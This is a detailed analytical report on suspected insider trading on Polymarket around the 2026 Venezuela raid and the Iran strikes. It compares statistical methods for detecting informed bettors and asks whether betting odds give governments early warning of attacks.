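The smaller figures are consistent. CBS News reported a stake of $32,537 on Maduro's removal by 31 January. Subtracting that from Axios's $436,760 leaves about $404,200, which agrees with the CFTC's figure. Dividing the stake by $436,760 gives an average price of about 7 cents a contract, as DeFi Rate reported. Mitts and Ofir published their higher figure before the indictment and do not explain it, so the Justice Department's $409,881 is the best estimate of the total profit.

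Prosecutors allege that Van Dyke withdrew most of the money on the day of the raid and sent most of his proceeds through a foreign cryptocurrency vault. On 6 January he allegedly asked Polymarket to delete the account, falsely claiming he had lost access to its email address. Polymarket says it had reported the trading to the authorities. Minter says Kalshi had earlier rejected Van Dyke as a customer. The public ledger made the bets conspicuous, but Polymarket's own records were probably more useful for identifying who placed them.

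Van Dyke has pleaded not guilty to three counts under the Commodity Exchange Act, one count of wire fraud and one count of making an unlawful monetary transaction. Jury selection began in Manhattan on 7 December 2026. ABC News' *Jury selection starts in trial of soldier who placed Polymarket bets* (2026) calls it the first insider trading trial involving a prediction market. Reuters expected the trial to last less than two weeks.

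The defence has not explicitly conceded that Van Dyke made the trades. His lawyer Mark Geragos told a hearing on 1 December that "all of this information was out there", according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *US soldier goes on trial over $400,000 Polymarket bets on Maduro raid*. The gambling consultant Dustin Gouker had earlier noted that news of the planned raid had leaked to several media outlets, so someone outside government could have traded on it. That could explain an anonymous bet, but it is harder to apply to Van Dyke if prosecutors prove that he helped to plan the raid.

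His lawyers may also argue that military rules on such betting were unclear. They sought to have the case dismissed by arguing that the contracts are not swaps, a type of financial contract covered by the act, but failed. Tupikova (2026), in *Van Dyke Polymarket Trial Set to Open Over Maduro Capture Bets*, reports that whether the contracts are swaps remains a question for the trial.

### The strikes on Iran of 28 February 2026

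The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February. Mitts and Ofir identified six newly created wallets that together made about $1.2 million from a contract on an American strike by that date, buying at prices as low as 10 cents. One of the accounts, "Magamyman", made about $553,000. It first traded 71 minutes before the news broke, when the market price implied a 17% chance of a strike. The first explosion may have come before the news, so the account may have traded less than 71 minutes before the attack.

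Other analysts reached different totals:

- Bubblemaps, a firm that maps connections between blockchain accounts, found at least six accounts that had made about $1 million, according to the Israeli business site CTech. All dated from February, and most had bet only on the timing of the attack.
- Bloomberg found eight wallets that had made over $520,000, as reported by Yang, in *伊朗战争相关预测市场异常交易累计4500万美元*. They bought within minutes of one another at about 12 to 36 cents, only hours before the first reports of strikes.

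Adding these totals together could count some wallets more than once. The eight wallets in Bloomberg's analysis together made less than Mitts and Ofir attribute to Magamyman alone, so the two analyses must have selected different accounts or calculated profits differently.

One of the Bubblemaps accounts lost a bet on an earlier date before staking $26,513 on 28 February and making over $174,000. The owner may have guessed wrong and then guessed again. But plans for an attack can change, so the lost bet doesn't rule out inside knowledge. The contract drew about $90 million of trading in total, so some people would have bought shortly before the strikes even if nothing had leaked.

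*Why Did Polymarket Trading Surge an Hour Before the Iran War Started?* (Overton and Pan, 2026), published in Byline Times in October, reported that bets predicting the war had jumped an hour before the strikes began. A few insiders can cause such a surge, because some trading bots look for signs that people are trading on knowledge the public lacks and alert their users to follow. A few large purchases can then set off many more by people who know nothing about the operation.

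These analyses rely on trading patterns, and none established who owned the wallets. Mitts and Ofir raise the possibility that foreign nationals were involved, which is reasonable given that two governments carried out the attack.

### The nine accounts linked by Bubblemaps

In May 2026 Bubblemaps described a case it considered more serious than Van Dyke's. CBS News' *Suspected insider accounts net $2.4 million on Polymarket Iran war bets* reported that the firm had found nine accounts it believed were connected. They had won 98% of more than 80 bets on American military action in the conflict with Iran, according to Quartz (2026). In the contract on a strike by 28 February, Bubblemaps first found four accounts, opened days before the attack, that had each made about $400,000. It then linked them to five others, according to the cryptocurrency site Coinlive.

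Nicolas Vaiman, the firm's founder, says that luck alone cannot explain the results. He is probably right, but the 80 winning bets were not all independent. If nine accounts each buy three contracts on a deadline ladder, one correctly predicted strike can produce 27 wins. Bubblemaps also started from accounts that had already won large sums, which makes a high success rate more likely. However, Mediaite's *60 Minutes Reveals Insider Trading on US Military Conflicts Is Exploding* describes dozens of winning bets on the specific dates of several turning points in the war, which a single lucky guess would not produce.

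If the nine accounts belong to one person or group, their bets may all reflect a single source of information. Vaiman told the cryptocurrency site ForkLog that his firm had no evidence that the owners were in the military, or even American. He thought someone had an unfair information advantage, but he inferred this from the pattern of bets. The advantage could have come from an official, a contractor, a foreign government or a stolen document.

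### How an outsider could win

Public information can sometimes justify a long-shot bet. Troop movements and diplomatic statements may persuade a careful observer that an attack is more likely than the market price implies. Someone who follows tanker flights closely may buy only a few hours before a strike, because the aircraft take off then, and that bet would look much like an insider's.

Some traders may also be hedging. A business that would lose money in a war might buy "Yes" even if it thought an attack unlikely. Mitts and Ofir acknowledge that they cannot see a trader's other investments, so they cannot tell whether an apparently confident bet was a hedge.

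Luck can explain individual winners too. If 1,000 people each buy a different contract at 7 cents, and the prices are accurate, about 70 of them will win. Reporters are more likely to notice those 70 than the losers. Luck is a weaker explanation for military betting as a whole, because the Anti-Corruption Data Collective found that more than half of long-shot military bets won.

A new account is suspicious mainly because insiders have a reason to avoid using an old one. But Polymarket's daily users more than tripled in a year, and a widely reported crisis attracts newcomers. The way analysts select accounts can also exaggerate the pattern of new accounts making well-timed bets. Block Scholes, a cryptocurrency research firm, excluded accounts that were older or had earned too little to suggest advance knowledge. That is a sensible way to find suspects, but the remaining accounts will all be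 fairly new and profitable, whether or not their owners knew anything.

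## How software finds informed bettors in the trading record

Reporters usually start with an account that has won a lot of money and then look for reasons to suspect it. Software can instead apply one rule to every Polymarket account, including the losers, and list those that match. Several research groups published such rules in 2026. The rules measure different things, and most work only after the outcome is known.

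Ranking accounts by profit isn't enough to identify insiders. Jia and Sun (2026) examined 1.54 million wallets in *Beyond Profit Rankings* and found that 69% had lost money, while the top 1% had earned 89% of all profits. That top group could include sports experts, arbitrage programs and lucky gamblers as well as insiders.

### Five signals for each bet

Mitts and Ofir score each wallet separately in each market, because an insider may know about one event and nothing else. Their score combines five measurements:

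- the size of the bet compared with other people's bets
- its size compared with the trader's own usual bets
- the profit
- how soon before the event the trader placed it
- how consistently the trader backed one side

The study covered more than 93,000 markets and nearly 50,000 wallets between February 2024 and February 2026. It flagged 210,718 wallet-market pairs, which won 69.9% of the time and made an estimated $143 million. A permutation test, which reshuffles the data many times, estimated the win rate expected from chance alone. The actual win rate was more than 60 standard deviations higher.

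Profit is one of the five signals, so the method partly selects for a high win rate. Luck is still a poor explanation for so large a difference, but a skilled analyst could produce the same pattern as an insider. In Columbia Law School's *Professor Joshua Mitts on Prediction Markets and Informed Trading*, Mitts mentions traders who modelled the 2024 presidential election county by county, and he counts their results as nonpublic information too. He describes the five-signal analysis as "just a statistical screen".

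The average flagged pair made only about $680, so most made far less than the six-figure wins on Iran and Venezuela. Mitts and Ofir say the $143 million total is almost certainly a lower bound, because they left out sales and positions under $500 and would miss insiders who keep their bets small. But the total also includes whatever the flagged traders earned through luck or legitimate research, so the profit from leaked secrets could be higher or lower.

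### Rerunning an account's history 10,000 times

Roberto Gomez-Cram, a finance researcher at London Business School, and his colleagues tried to separate skill from luck in $13.76 billion of trading by 1.72 million accounts from 2023 to 2025. They simulated each account's trading 10,000 times. Each simulation kept the event, size, price and time of every trade but randomly decided, for each event, whether to swap all the account's buys and sells. They counted an account as skilled if fewer than 5% of its simulations matched or beat its real profit.

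*Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (Nechepurenko, 2026), a comparison of detection methods, reports that about 3% of accounts qualified as skilled. When Gomez-Cram's team classified accounts on some events and tested them on others, 44% of the skilled accounts qualified again, compared with about 10% in studies of mutual-fund managers. In *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?*, Gomez-Cram credits this small group with most of the information that reaches prices.

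The test cannot detect someone who trades on a single secret. Flipping a trade turns its profit into an equal loss, so an account that won $400,000 on one event would also win $400,000 in about half of the reruns. An account that is always right still needs at least five events to qualify, because the chance of guessing all five correctly is 1 in 32, or about 3%. Gomez-Cram's team set a minimum of ten events for its main analysis.

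Skill can also come from many sources. Sports and politics each account for about 36% of Polymarket's trading volume and cryptocurrency for another 19%, so a bettor who reads injury news quickly can pass the test as easily as an official with access to war plans. Nechepurenko recommends testing each category separately, although this leaves fewer events to test per account.

If the test works as Nechepurenko describes, it may also overstate the skill of people who buy near-certainties. Suppose someone with no special knowledge buys contracts on ten unrelated events at 90 cents each, and the prices are accurate. The chance that all ten win is 35%. If they do, only about one rerun in a thousand would match the profit, so the account would count as skilled until its first loss.

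### New accounts that bet on one event

Gomez-Cram's team wrote a separate rule to catch insiders the first test misses. An account matches if it opened in the seven days before an event, traded only on that event and placed no trades after the market settled. It must also have traded at least $1,000 and made at least $1,000 in profit. The rule flagged 1,950 accounts, with an average profit of about $15,000 and a median of $2,758.

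The direction of these accounts' bets predicted the final outcomes well, as expected, because only profitable accounts were on the list. According to crypto.news, their bets also moved prices 7 to 12 times more per dollar than those of the skilled traders. Other traders may have recognised the accounts as informed, or the accounts may have bet in thinly traded markets, where any large order moves the price.

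Nobody has established how many of the 1,950 were insiders, so the rule's precision is unknown. Nechepurenko points out that it would also match newcomers attracted by a big news story, accounts opened to collect promotional rewards, bots built for one event, and regular traders who use a fresh account for privacy. Researchers could partly check the rule by counting the accounts that meet its other conditions but lost at least $1,000. If the ratio of winners to losers is about what the prices implied, most of the winners were probably lucky.

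### How much of the price move came before the news

A leak may also show up in the price of a contract, whoever placed the bets. Nechepurenko (2026), in *ForesightFlow*, proposes an Information Leakage Score, which measures how much of a contract's total price movement happened before the public news:

leakage score = (price when the news breaks − opening price) ÷ (final value − opening price)

Suppose a contract opens at $0.10, trades at $0.40 when the news breaks and finally pays $1. The price rose $0.30 before the news, out of a total rise of $0.90, so the score is 0.30 ÷ 0.90, or 0.33. A score of 0 means the price when the news broke was the same as the opening price, and a score of 1 means it had already reached its final value. A negative score means the price had moved away from its final value by the time the news broke.

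The same formula works over shorter periods. If the price in the example was already $0.35 a day before the news, the one-day score is 0.05 ÷ 0.65, or about 0.08, so most of the early rise happened before the last day. A high score doesn't prove a leak, because a visible military build-up can also raise the price before an attack.

The ratio is misleading when a contract opens close to its final value. If a contract opens at $0.94 and reaches $0.996 before the news, it scores 0.93 even though its price has risen by less than six cents. Nechepurenko therefore scores only contracts that open between $0.10 and $0.90 and eventually move by at least five cents. The score must also stay roughly the same when the assumed time of the news shifts.

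Much of the difficulty lies in establishing exactly when the news broke. Polymarket's public record usually has no link to the article that settled a political question, so Nechepurenko assumed in a pilot study that the news broke 24 hours before settlement. On that assumption, the scores of 725 contracts tied to specific events looked no different from those of a control group. The original score also didn't cover contracts on whether something will happen by a deadline, which most of the documented insider cases involve.

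A version of the score for contracts with deadlines uses the price one minute before the first public report of the event. Nechepurenko tried it on a contract about whether American forces would enter Iran by 30 April 2026, which had drawn $269 million in trading. Software that searched news reports with a language model dated the event to 3 April, when American forces carried out a rescue operation. The score was 0.11 measured from then, but −0.33 measured from an hour before settlement, because most traders had decided that a rescue would not count and the price had fallen almost to zero. Polymarket's settlement process then ruled that the rescue did count.

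The deadline version did poorly on a larger scale. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (Nechepurenko, 2026) started with 12,708 contracts on military, regulatory and corporate events. Only 88 produced a score, and only 12 of those scores were stable when the assumed time changed. Only one of the 32 contracts linked to publicly documented cases of suspected insider trading was usable. It concerned American regulators' approval of Bitcoin funds and scored 0.012, which means almost no early movement. None of the contracts on Venezuela or the 2026 Iran conflict qualified. Words such as "strike" and "custody" often made it unclear which moment counted as the event.

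The median score was also negative in every group Nechepurenko examined, partly because a deadline contract normally loses value as time passes and nothing happens. If a contract opens at $0.50 and drifts down to $0.20, and insiders then push it up to $0.30 just before an attack, its score is −0.20 ÷ 0.50, or −0.4, despite the leak. Subtracting the expected decline raised the median for recent military and corporate contracts from −0.55 to −0.34, so the decline is probably not the only cause. The score does not yet work for detecting military leaks. It would also miss an insider whose bets were too small to move the price.

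### Long-shot bets that win too often

The Anti-Corruption Data Collective found 66,425 long-shot bets, from 10,944 wallets, in all the markets Polymarket settled between January 2021 and mid-March 2026. The Collective counts a bet as a long shot only if it cost 35 cents a contract or less, so at most 35% of these bets should win if prices are accurate.

| Type of market | Long-shot bets that won |
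|---|---:|
| All markets | 14% |
| All political markets | 25% |
| Elections | 23.5% |
| Military and defence | 51.8% |

This comparison is more informative than a list of suspicious winners because it includes the losing bets. The timing also fits informed trading. The Collective found that winning long shots outnumbered losing ones in five of the six two-hour periods before military markets settled.

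However, many of these bets depend on the same few events, as did those of the nine accounts that Bubblemaps linked. *Whether Is Not When* (2026) counts 63 deadlines on Polymarket's 2026 ladder for an American strike on Iran.

Suppose that people make 100 long-shot bets at 20 cents, and 60 of them win. If the bets are independent, the expected number of wins is 20, with a standard deviation of 4, so 60 is practically impossible by chance. But if there are 20 bets on each of five independent events, 60 wins mean only that three of the five events happened. The chance of at least three happening is about 6%.

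Jia and Sun found a similar problem in simulations of tests for skilled wallets. When their test allowed for bets that shared an event, about 0.5% of the wallets it identified as skilled were false discoveries. The figure rose to between 12.5% and 39.4%, depending on the simulation, when the test treated the bets as independent.

The 52% figure is less certain because many bets depend on the same event, but that doesn't by itself push the figure up. Informed trading remains a reasonable explanation for at least part of the gap, especially since military markets stand out from election markets, where many people also bet on the same event. Counting independent military events rather than bets would better show how strong the evidence is.

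Some of the winners may also have been reacting to an attack that had already begun. The Collective timed bets by counting back from when a market settled, and notes that fast traders exploit outdated prices between an event and the settlement. It removed bets placed after the bombing from its June 2025 case study, but in the wider count, a trader who bought at an old price seconds after the first explosion could look like an insider.

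In August 2026 the Anti-Corruption Data Collective tried to narrow the search to individual wallets. Its *Classifying Insider Trading Risk* describes the "orca", a wallet that bets on few topics and wins at least three-quarters of its long shots. Nieberg (2026), in *Gamblers have made $8 million on Polymarket betting on military operations*, gives the limits as fewer than 100 markets and two topics. The Collective found 152 such wallets in military markets. They staked $2 million on military long shots, won 97.2% of those bets and made $8 million.

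The 97.2% figure is weak evidence of inside knowledge because the Collective chose these wallets partly for winning, and anyone who wins a long shot by luck and never bets again has a perfect record. A better test is whether there are more successful wallets than luck would produce.

The Collective's earlier study allows a rough version of that test. In markets decided by institutions such as militaries, courts and central banks, 18% of the wallets that made long-shot bets won at least 90% of them. In elections and similar markets, where few people could know the result, the share was 11%. If the election figure represents luck, about six in ten of the near-perfect wallets in the institutional markets were probably lucky too. That leaves about four in ten to explain, in markets that cover much more than military action.

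The profile gives investigators a short list of wallets. According to the Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Prediction market traders mimic potential military insiders, threatening operational security*, more than half of these wallets made their first long-shot bet within two days of opening. They were also more likely than other long-shot bettors to use well-known exchanges and to convert their winnings into ordinary currency, which suggests the owners were not regular cryptocurrency users. But the money often passed through wallets that pool many customers' funds, and the Collective could not trace it to individuals. Police could ask a court to make the companies that run those pooled wallets identify the bettors.

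### Comparing the methods on the Van Dyke case

The bets that prosecutors attribute to Gannon Van Dyke provide a rare chance to compare the methods on a case that has reached court.

| Method | What it examines | Result for the alleged account |
|---|---|---|
| Five-signal score | One wallet's bets in one market | Probably high |
| Direction-flipping test | An account's whole history | Lucky, not skilled |
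| One-event rule | A new account's short life | Apparently flagged |
| Leakage score | A contract's price | Could not be calculated |
| Specialised-wallet profile | A wallet's long-shot bets | Appears to match |

Gomez-Cram's team describes three accounts that bet on Maduro's removal. One made $409,882, about a dollar more than the $409,881 that prosecutors allege. The match is very unlikely to be a coincidence, though the team doesn't identify the owner.

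This is a weaker test of the one-event rule than it appears, because the team used the Maduro case to justify the rule before applying it to other accounts. The account also barely fits the rule, since it opened on 27 December, seven days before the raid, and the alleged bets covered four contracts that would have to be counted as one event. Another of the three accounts later made a $4,000 trade in an unrelated market, so a strict reading of the rule would exclude it.

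The account appears to match the specialised-wallet profile as well. Nearly all the alleged stake went on Maduro's removal at about 7 cents a contract, and the smaller bets that lost were below the $2,500 minimum for a long shot. The Collective reports that its profile captures most of the worst cases in earlier news coverage. Mitts and Ofir use the same account as one of their main examples, and it has the features that score highly in their method: a large, profitable, one-sided bet, much bigger than the trader's earlier ones and placed hours before the event.

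One case is weak evidence of how many other insiders each method would find. Mitts considers Van Dyke an exception who was easy to trace because he had used a personal email address.

### Detection while a market is still open

Most of these methods need information that nobody has until the outcome. Profit and win rates depend on the outcome itself, and the one-event rule also requires an account to stop trading. The deadline version of the leakage score needs the time of the event, so at best it works between the first news reports and the market's settlement. The direction-flipping test needs a long record of settled bets, but once an account has one, software can follow its new trades as they happen.

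As soon as a bet is placed, software can also measure its size, price and direction, along with the account's age, past markets and source of money. A live version of the one-event rule could look for large bets by new accounts on a single event. Without the profit condition, it would also flag new customers whose large bets go on to lose. The specialised-wallet profile has a similar problem, because an insider placing a first long-shot bet has no record of winning.

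Nechepurenko's proposed live detector combines account data with the flow of orders. One of its measurements is order imbalance:

order imbalance = (purchases − sales) ÷ (purchases + sales)

If traders buy $90,000 of "Yes" contracts in an hour and sell $10,000, the imbalance is 0.8. The detector would also measure how far each dollar of trading moves the price and whether trades arrive in clusters. A separate score for unfamiliar wallets adds points if the wallet is less than 48 hours old, has traded in fewer than three markets, gets its money from few sources, or bets within two hours of settlement. The last test is hard to apply in live use, because a contract on an attack may settle as soon as the attack happens, and only an insider would know in advance when that will be.

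The shortage of confirmed cases also makes such a detector hard to train. Nechepurenko estimates that there are only about 10 to 30 clear examples over two years. A hypothetical detector that catches 70% of leaks and wrongly flags 20% of other markets has a likelihood ratio of 3.5. If 1 market in 100 contains a leak, only about 3% of its alarms will be correct.

Commercial tools already send alerts. In a personal blog post, *The Absolute Insider Mess of Prediction Markets*, Dubach describes one called Polysights, which has 24,000 users, and reports that about 85% of the trades it flagged won. This figure is hard to interpret without the prices. If the bets were bought at 85 cents, an 85% win rate is what the price implies, but at 20 cents it would be far above the implied 20%.

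Language models can help check whether public news explains a bet. Jia and Sun built a system in which several AI agents examine a wallet's history, the contract's rules, the order book and recent news, and another agent challenges their conclusions. In one test, a trader had bought $443 of contracts on JD Vance winning the 2028 Republican presidential nomination, about 3.5 times the account's usual purchase. The agents found a report of an activist's personal endorsement and noted that it was not a formal endorsement by the activist's organisation. Such a system could save an investigator a lot of reading, but Jia and Sun haven't measured how often its explanations are correct.

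### Bots that copy suspected insiders

Many people watch Polymarket's public trades to copy them. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective found that in the markets around the June 2025 and February 2026 strikes on Iran, specialised wallets took positions first, and large traders and bots followed. Nieberg reports that one series of these early bets came about 48 hours before the 2026 strikes.

The order of the bets is consistent with copying but doesn't prove it, since the later traders may have been responding to the same news. The specialised wallets may also come first partly because the Collective selected wallets that had won bets at 35 cents or less, and contracts are usually that cheap only before other buyers push up the price.

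Copying makes a leak much easier to notice. An insider's $10,000 bet might attract little attention, but another $100,000 from followers could move the price and set off more alerts. Copying also makes the leak harder to investigate. A successful copier's bet may be large, one-sided and well timed, so it may score as highly as the insider's. An analyst who counts 20 suspicious wallets could be looking at one insider and 19 copiers. Followers can also cause a false alarm by copying a confident gambler who is mistaken.

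Copying is a less reliable way to make money. Dubach mentions a bot that reportedly turned $5,700 into $80,000, but failed bots get less publicity. The Collective found that large traders and bots took most of the profit in these markets, yet their returns averaged −2% and −1% respectively. A few very successful accounts could explain both results.

Jia and Sun tested copying profitable traders with real money in October 2026. Their program monitored the traders' wallets and copied their purchases with $1 bets within five minutes, if the price had risen no more than five cents. Of its 20 live purchases, 13 cost more than the original trader had paid, and the median difference was one cent. The account lost $3.04 of about $20 staked. A simulation with 283 purchases made the equivalent of $44, but one cryptocurrency bet earned $56, so the other 282 lost about $12 overall.

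That experiment is too small to show that copying is never profitable, and most of the copied bets were on sports, video games or cryptocurrency. A foreign intelligence service could watch the same wallets without betting, so it would lose nothing if the price had already risen by a few cents.

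## Whether betting prices warn of an attack in time

If insiders' purchases push up the price of a Polymarket contract on an attack, a government that fears the attack can watch the price without identifying the insiders. Stephen and Raymond Ferris recommended prediction-market odds as leading indicators of security threats in "The Market Knows Best", a 2025 article in the US Army's *Military Intelligence Professional Bulletin*. The Preamble's *A Casino for Military Intelligence* also mentions the bulletin's support for using Polymarket data in threat assessments. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Precision-Guided Predictions* calls such a market a "high-fidelity sensor" because people with inside knowledge can bet on it. The idea is older than Polymarket. In 2003 the Pentagon cancelled its own planned exchange for bets on Middle Eastern politics after senators objected.

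Polymarket prices contain much more information about whether an attack will happen than about when. Sizheng Fan, Yinghe Sun and Rong Zhao reached this conclusion in *Whether Is Not When*, published in October 2026. They used all 1.24 billion trades on the exchange from November 2022 to late September 2026.

### Why accuracy figures mislead

In March 2025 Polymarket reported that its prices were 90.4% accurate a month before markets settled, counting a price of at least 50 cents as a forecast of "Yes" and a lower price as "No". The Atlas Institute (2026) cites similar figures as evidence that the exchange can repeatedly give reliable odds up to a month ahead. But 74% of Polymarket's settled yes-or-no markets ended in "No", so always forecasting "No" would have been 74% accurate. A better test of warning is recall, the share of attacks that prices forecast beforehand.

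Twenty-five contracts on the deadline ladder were still trading a week before the American strike on Iran of 28 February 2026. Seven had deadlines before the strike, and all were correctly priced below 50 cents. The strike settled the other 18 as "Yes", but only eight of them had been priced above 50 cents, all with deadlines at the end of March or later. Accuracy was 60% (15 of 25) and recall was 44% (8 of 18).

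### How far ahead prices moved

To measure recall more widely, Fan and colleagues started with 3,686 markets on geopolitical conflicts. They kept those that ended in "Yes" because of a sudden event, such as a strike or a ceasefire, and merged markets settled by the same event. An AI agent then searched the web twice for the earliest report of each event that met the contract's rules, and a third search resolved disagreements. The team dropped events whose times still differed by more than six hours, which left 208 events.

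For each one, they followed the most heavily traded contract that the event settled as "Yes". A week before the first report, 43% of the contracts then trading cost at least 50 cents. A day before, the share was 56%. For comparison, the team used 51 interest-rate decisions by central banks, which announce their meeting dates in advance. Prices correctly predicted 98% of these decisions a week ahead and all 51 a day ahead.

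The 56% recall is 109 out of 193 events, which excludes 15 others whose chosen contract had not yet started trading. If those count as misses, recall falls to 52%. The sample also leaves out attacks on which nobody had listed a contract, so recall for all attacks is probably lower still.

Many contracts also open too late to give much warning. For 76 of the 208 events, the contract opened less than a week beforehand. *Empirical Evaluation of Deadline-Resolved Information Leakage on Documented Polymarket Insider Cases* (Nechepurenko, 2026) examined a separate sample of 18 military and geopolitical contracts that ended in "Yes" and found that the median event came 2.9 days after trading began.

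Recall rose to 64% six hours before the first report and 78% one minute before. Leaks or errors in the dates could explain some of that late rise. In 157 of 353 markets, the price had reached near-certainty before the earliest report the agent found, with a median lead of three hours. The searches probably missed some earlier reports, so the study can't reliably show what happened in the last few hours.

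Military strikes were among the hardest events to predict. A day ahead, the median price was 97 cents for talks, meetings and calls, but only 32 cents for the 49 strikes and 22 ceasefires. Governments have more reason to hide a strike than a meeting. The study found no sign that more heavily traded contracts gave earlier warning.

Prices varied greatly with the contract's deadline. The day before the event, the median price was 10 cents for contracts that expired within a day after it and 78 cents for those that expired at least 90 days after it. A contract with a distant deadline can therefore count as a correct prediction even if traders expected the attack months later than it happened.

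### Separating whether from when

The price of one contract combines the chance that an event will happen with the chance that it will happen soon enough. A deadline ladder makes it possible to separate them:

chance by a given date = chance by the last deadline × chance by that date, if the event happens by the last deadline

On 21 February 2026, a week before the strike on Iran, a contract on a strike by 28 February cost 20 cents and one on a strike by 31 December cost 75 cents. These prices implied a 75% chance of a strike by the end of the year. If one came by then, the implied chance that it would come by 28 February was 0.20 ÷ 0.75, or about 27%.

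Someone who relied on the betting prices would have been most alarmed in January and fairly relaxed on 27 February, the day before the strike. The contract for a strike by 31 January reached 78 cents on 14 January but ended in "No". The February contract fell from near 60 cents on 30 January to 7 cents on 27 February. IBTimes UK's *Suspicious Polymarket Bet Sparks Fears of US Strike on Iran* compared a sharp rise in the odds with the bets before the Venezuelan raid and suggested that secret information might be behind it.

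Still, the 20-cent price gave some warning. If the 75% chance had been spread evenly over the rest of the year, the chance of a strike in the next week would have been only about 3%. Traders thought a strike was far more likely that week than in an average week, though still unlikely.

Fan and colleagues measured this kind of information across 282 ladders, taking a reading at midnight UTC each day. They used the log score, which depends on the probability that a forecast gave to what actually happened:

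log score = log₂(probability given to the actual outcome)

Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the score splits exactly into two parts, one for whether a strike happens and one for when. With only the two Iran contracts above, a strike by 28 February scores log₂(0.20), or −2.32. The "whether" part is log₂(0.75), or −0.42, and the "when" part is log₂(0.27), or −1.91. A perfect forecast scores 0, so most of the shortfall came from the "when" part.

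They then compared the prices with two simpler forecasts. The forecast of whether an event would happen used how often events on similar ladders had happened. The forecast of when it would happen spread the market's own overall probability evenly over the remaining days. Prices added 0.25 bits a day about whether and 0.04 bits a day about when, with timing making up 13% of the total. A gain of one bit doubles the probability given to the actual outcome, so 0.25 bits raises it by about 19% and 0.04 bits by about 3%.

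That share is low partly because two-thirds of the daily readings came from events that never happened, which have no date to forecast. When the event did happen, prices added 0.11 bits of information about its date. Nearly all the timing information came from days when traders already considered the event at least 50% likely.

The estimate is also uncertain. Many ladders concern the same confrontation, such as the one between the United States and Iran, so the 338 ladders in the full dataset represent only 45 separate conflicts. When the team allowed for this, the uncertainty range for the timing gain included zero. The gain in predicting whether an event would happen was clearly positive.

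Dates inferred from prices were often far off. For 50 events, the team treated the first deadline priced at 50 cents or more as the market's implied date. A day before the event, 42 of the 50 had an implied date. These dates were a median of 18 days too late, and only 11 were within three days of the event. In the other eight cases, no deadline had reached 50 cents.

### Warnings for the next seven days

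The price of the first contract that expires at least a week from now can overstate the risk of an attack within the week, because the contract's deadline may be much later and its price includes the chance of a later attack. Using the whole ladder of contracts corrects for this by assuming that the daily risk is constant between consecutive deadlines.

The contract for 31 March cost 63 cents on 21 February. Suppose someone wanted to estimate the chance of a strike within two weeks, by 7 March, and had only this contract and the one for 28 February. Using the March contract alone would give an estimate of 63%. Starting from the February price and spreading the difference between the two prices evenly over March would give about 33%.

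The study tested both approaches on 12,573 ladder-days (one ladder on one day). An event followed 494 of them within seven days, a base rate of 3.9%.

| Warning rule | Recall | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|
| One contract, threshold set to catch half | 50% | 21.1% |
| Whole ladder, threshold set to catch half | 50% | 26.5% |
| One contract at 50 cents or more | 43.5% | 24.1% |
| Whole ladder at 50% or more | 18.8% | 44.5% |

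When the whole ladder caught half of the cases, only about one warning in four was right. The hypothetical alarm at the start had similar precision but caught 80% of operations. The ladder's figures imply a likelihood ratio of about 9, with warnings on about 6% of the days that no event followed. Warnings at a stricter threshold are more likely to be right, but they miss four cases in five.

The count is by day, so it may understate the value of early warnings. If a ladder showed danger continuously for three weeks before a strike, its first two weeks of warnings would count as false, even if a defender had used that time to disperse aircraft.

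The team trained a machine-learning model on features of ladders from other conflicts, but it gave worse warnings than the simple calculation from the prices.

### Why insider bets add so little

These results seem to conflict with the large profits that new accounts made just before the strikes on Iran. To see where such profits came from, Fan and colleagues split each trade's profit in the same way as the log score. Someone who bought the February contract at 20 cents on 21 February made 80 cents when the strike came. About 7 cents came from correctly predicting that a strike would happen and 73 cents from correctly predicting the date.

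Across 9.3 million trades, gains and losses from timing totalled $836 million, compared with $662 million from whether events happened. Some of the timing profit probably reflects skill. The study estimates that 7–11% of accounts with trades on at least ten ladders had real skill at timing. Accounts that looked skilled in the first half of the data were more likely than others to do well in the second half.

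But timing profits don't require inside knowledge. Someone who bet against a strike in January, when "Yes" cost 78 cents, made a timing profit by doubting that it would come so soon. The accounts with significant timing profits also usually posted offers and waited for someone else to accept them, which seems more typical of patient professional traders than of people with a few hours to use a secret.

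The team then tested whether purchases over the previous 24 hours by new accounts, the largest 1% of accounts and accounts with timing skill helped to predict an event within one or three days. In the three-day test, a model using prices alone assigned a higher risk to a day shortly before an event than to an ordinary day 93.5% of the time. Adding the groups' purchases lowered that to 92.3%. New and large accounts did buy slightly more before events, but this added practically no predictive information beyond current prices.

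A few people may know the date of an attack and profit from it, while many others place similar bets because of a rumour or a hunch. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective counted long-shot military bets and found that nearly half lost. A model that adds up purchases by all new accounts will mix those of a few insiders with those of everyone else who recently joined.

Prices may also already reflect what insiders know. If insiders push up the price and bots quickly copy them, someone who has seen the price learns little more from seeing who bought. The test shows only that the purchases added nothing beyond the price, so insiders may still have had an effect.

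The most suspicious bets may also come too late for a daily test to catch. *Prediction Markets Face Scrutiny Over Geopolitical Forecasting* (2026), which summarises a New York Times analysis, reports that the odds of a strike on Iran stayed between 7% and 26% for most of 27 February. More than 150 accounts then bet about $855,000 within hours of the attack. Overton and Pan report that the surge came between 05:00 and 06:00 UTC on 28 February and that the first strikes came at 06:15. The study's last daily reading before the attack was at midnight, about five hours before the surge.

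A program that checked every minute could have detected the surge, but it would have given at most a little over an hour's warning. That might be enough to move people into shelters or alert air defences. The program would also have had to avoid raising an alarm during similar surges that were not followed by an attack, and the study does not measure how common those are.

Some operations leave no such trace. Nechepurenko found that the price of the contract on American forces entering Iran by 30 April fell during the day before they entered on 3 April, and did not change in the last two hours. This is only one case, and the event's recorded time is exactly midnight, which suggests that the search found only the date. The operation was also a rescue, so insiders probably had less time to bet than before a planned strike.

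### Whether any government has acted on the odds

There is no publicly documented case of a government moving forces, raising an alert or changing a plan because of prediction-market prices. In an October 2026 memo forbidding troops from using nonpublic information to bet, US defence secretary Pete Hegseth wrote, "Our enemies watch movements in these markets." The published extracts name no country or incident, and ABC News' *New Pentagon directive bans troops from using nonpublic info to bet* (2026) reports that a defence official had nothing to add to the memo.

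The claim is plausible, because watching these markets takes little effort. The Council on Foreign Relations calls them "uniquely transparent venues for adversaries" to exploit leaks, and Minter points out that a foreign intelligence service wouldn't need to know who had placed a bet. In the Venezuelan case, however, the account linked to Van Dyke paid an average of about 7 cents a contract, so the price alone would not have given Maduro's guards much reason to move him.

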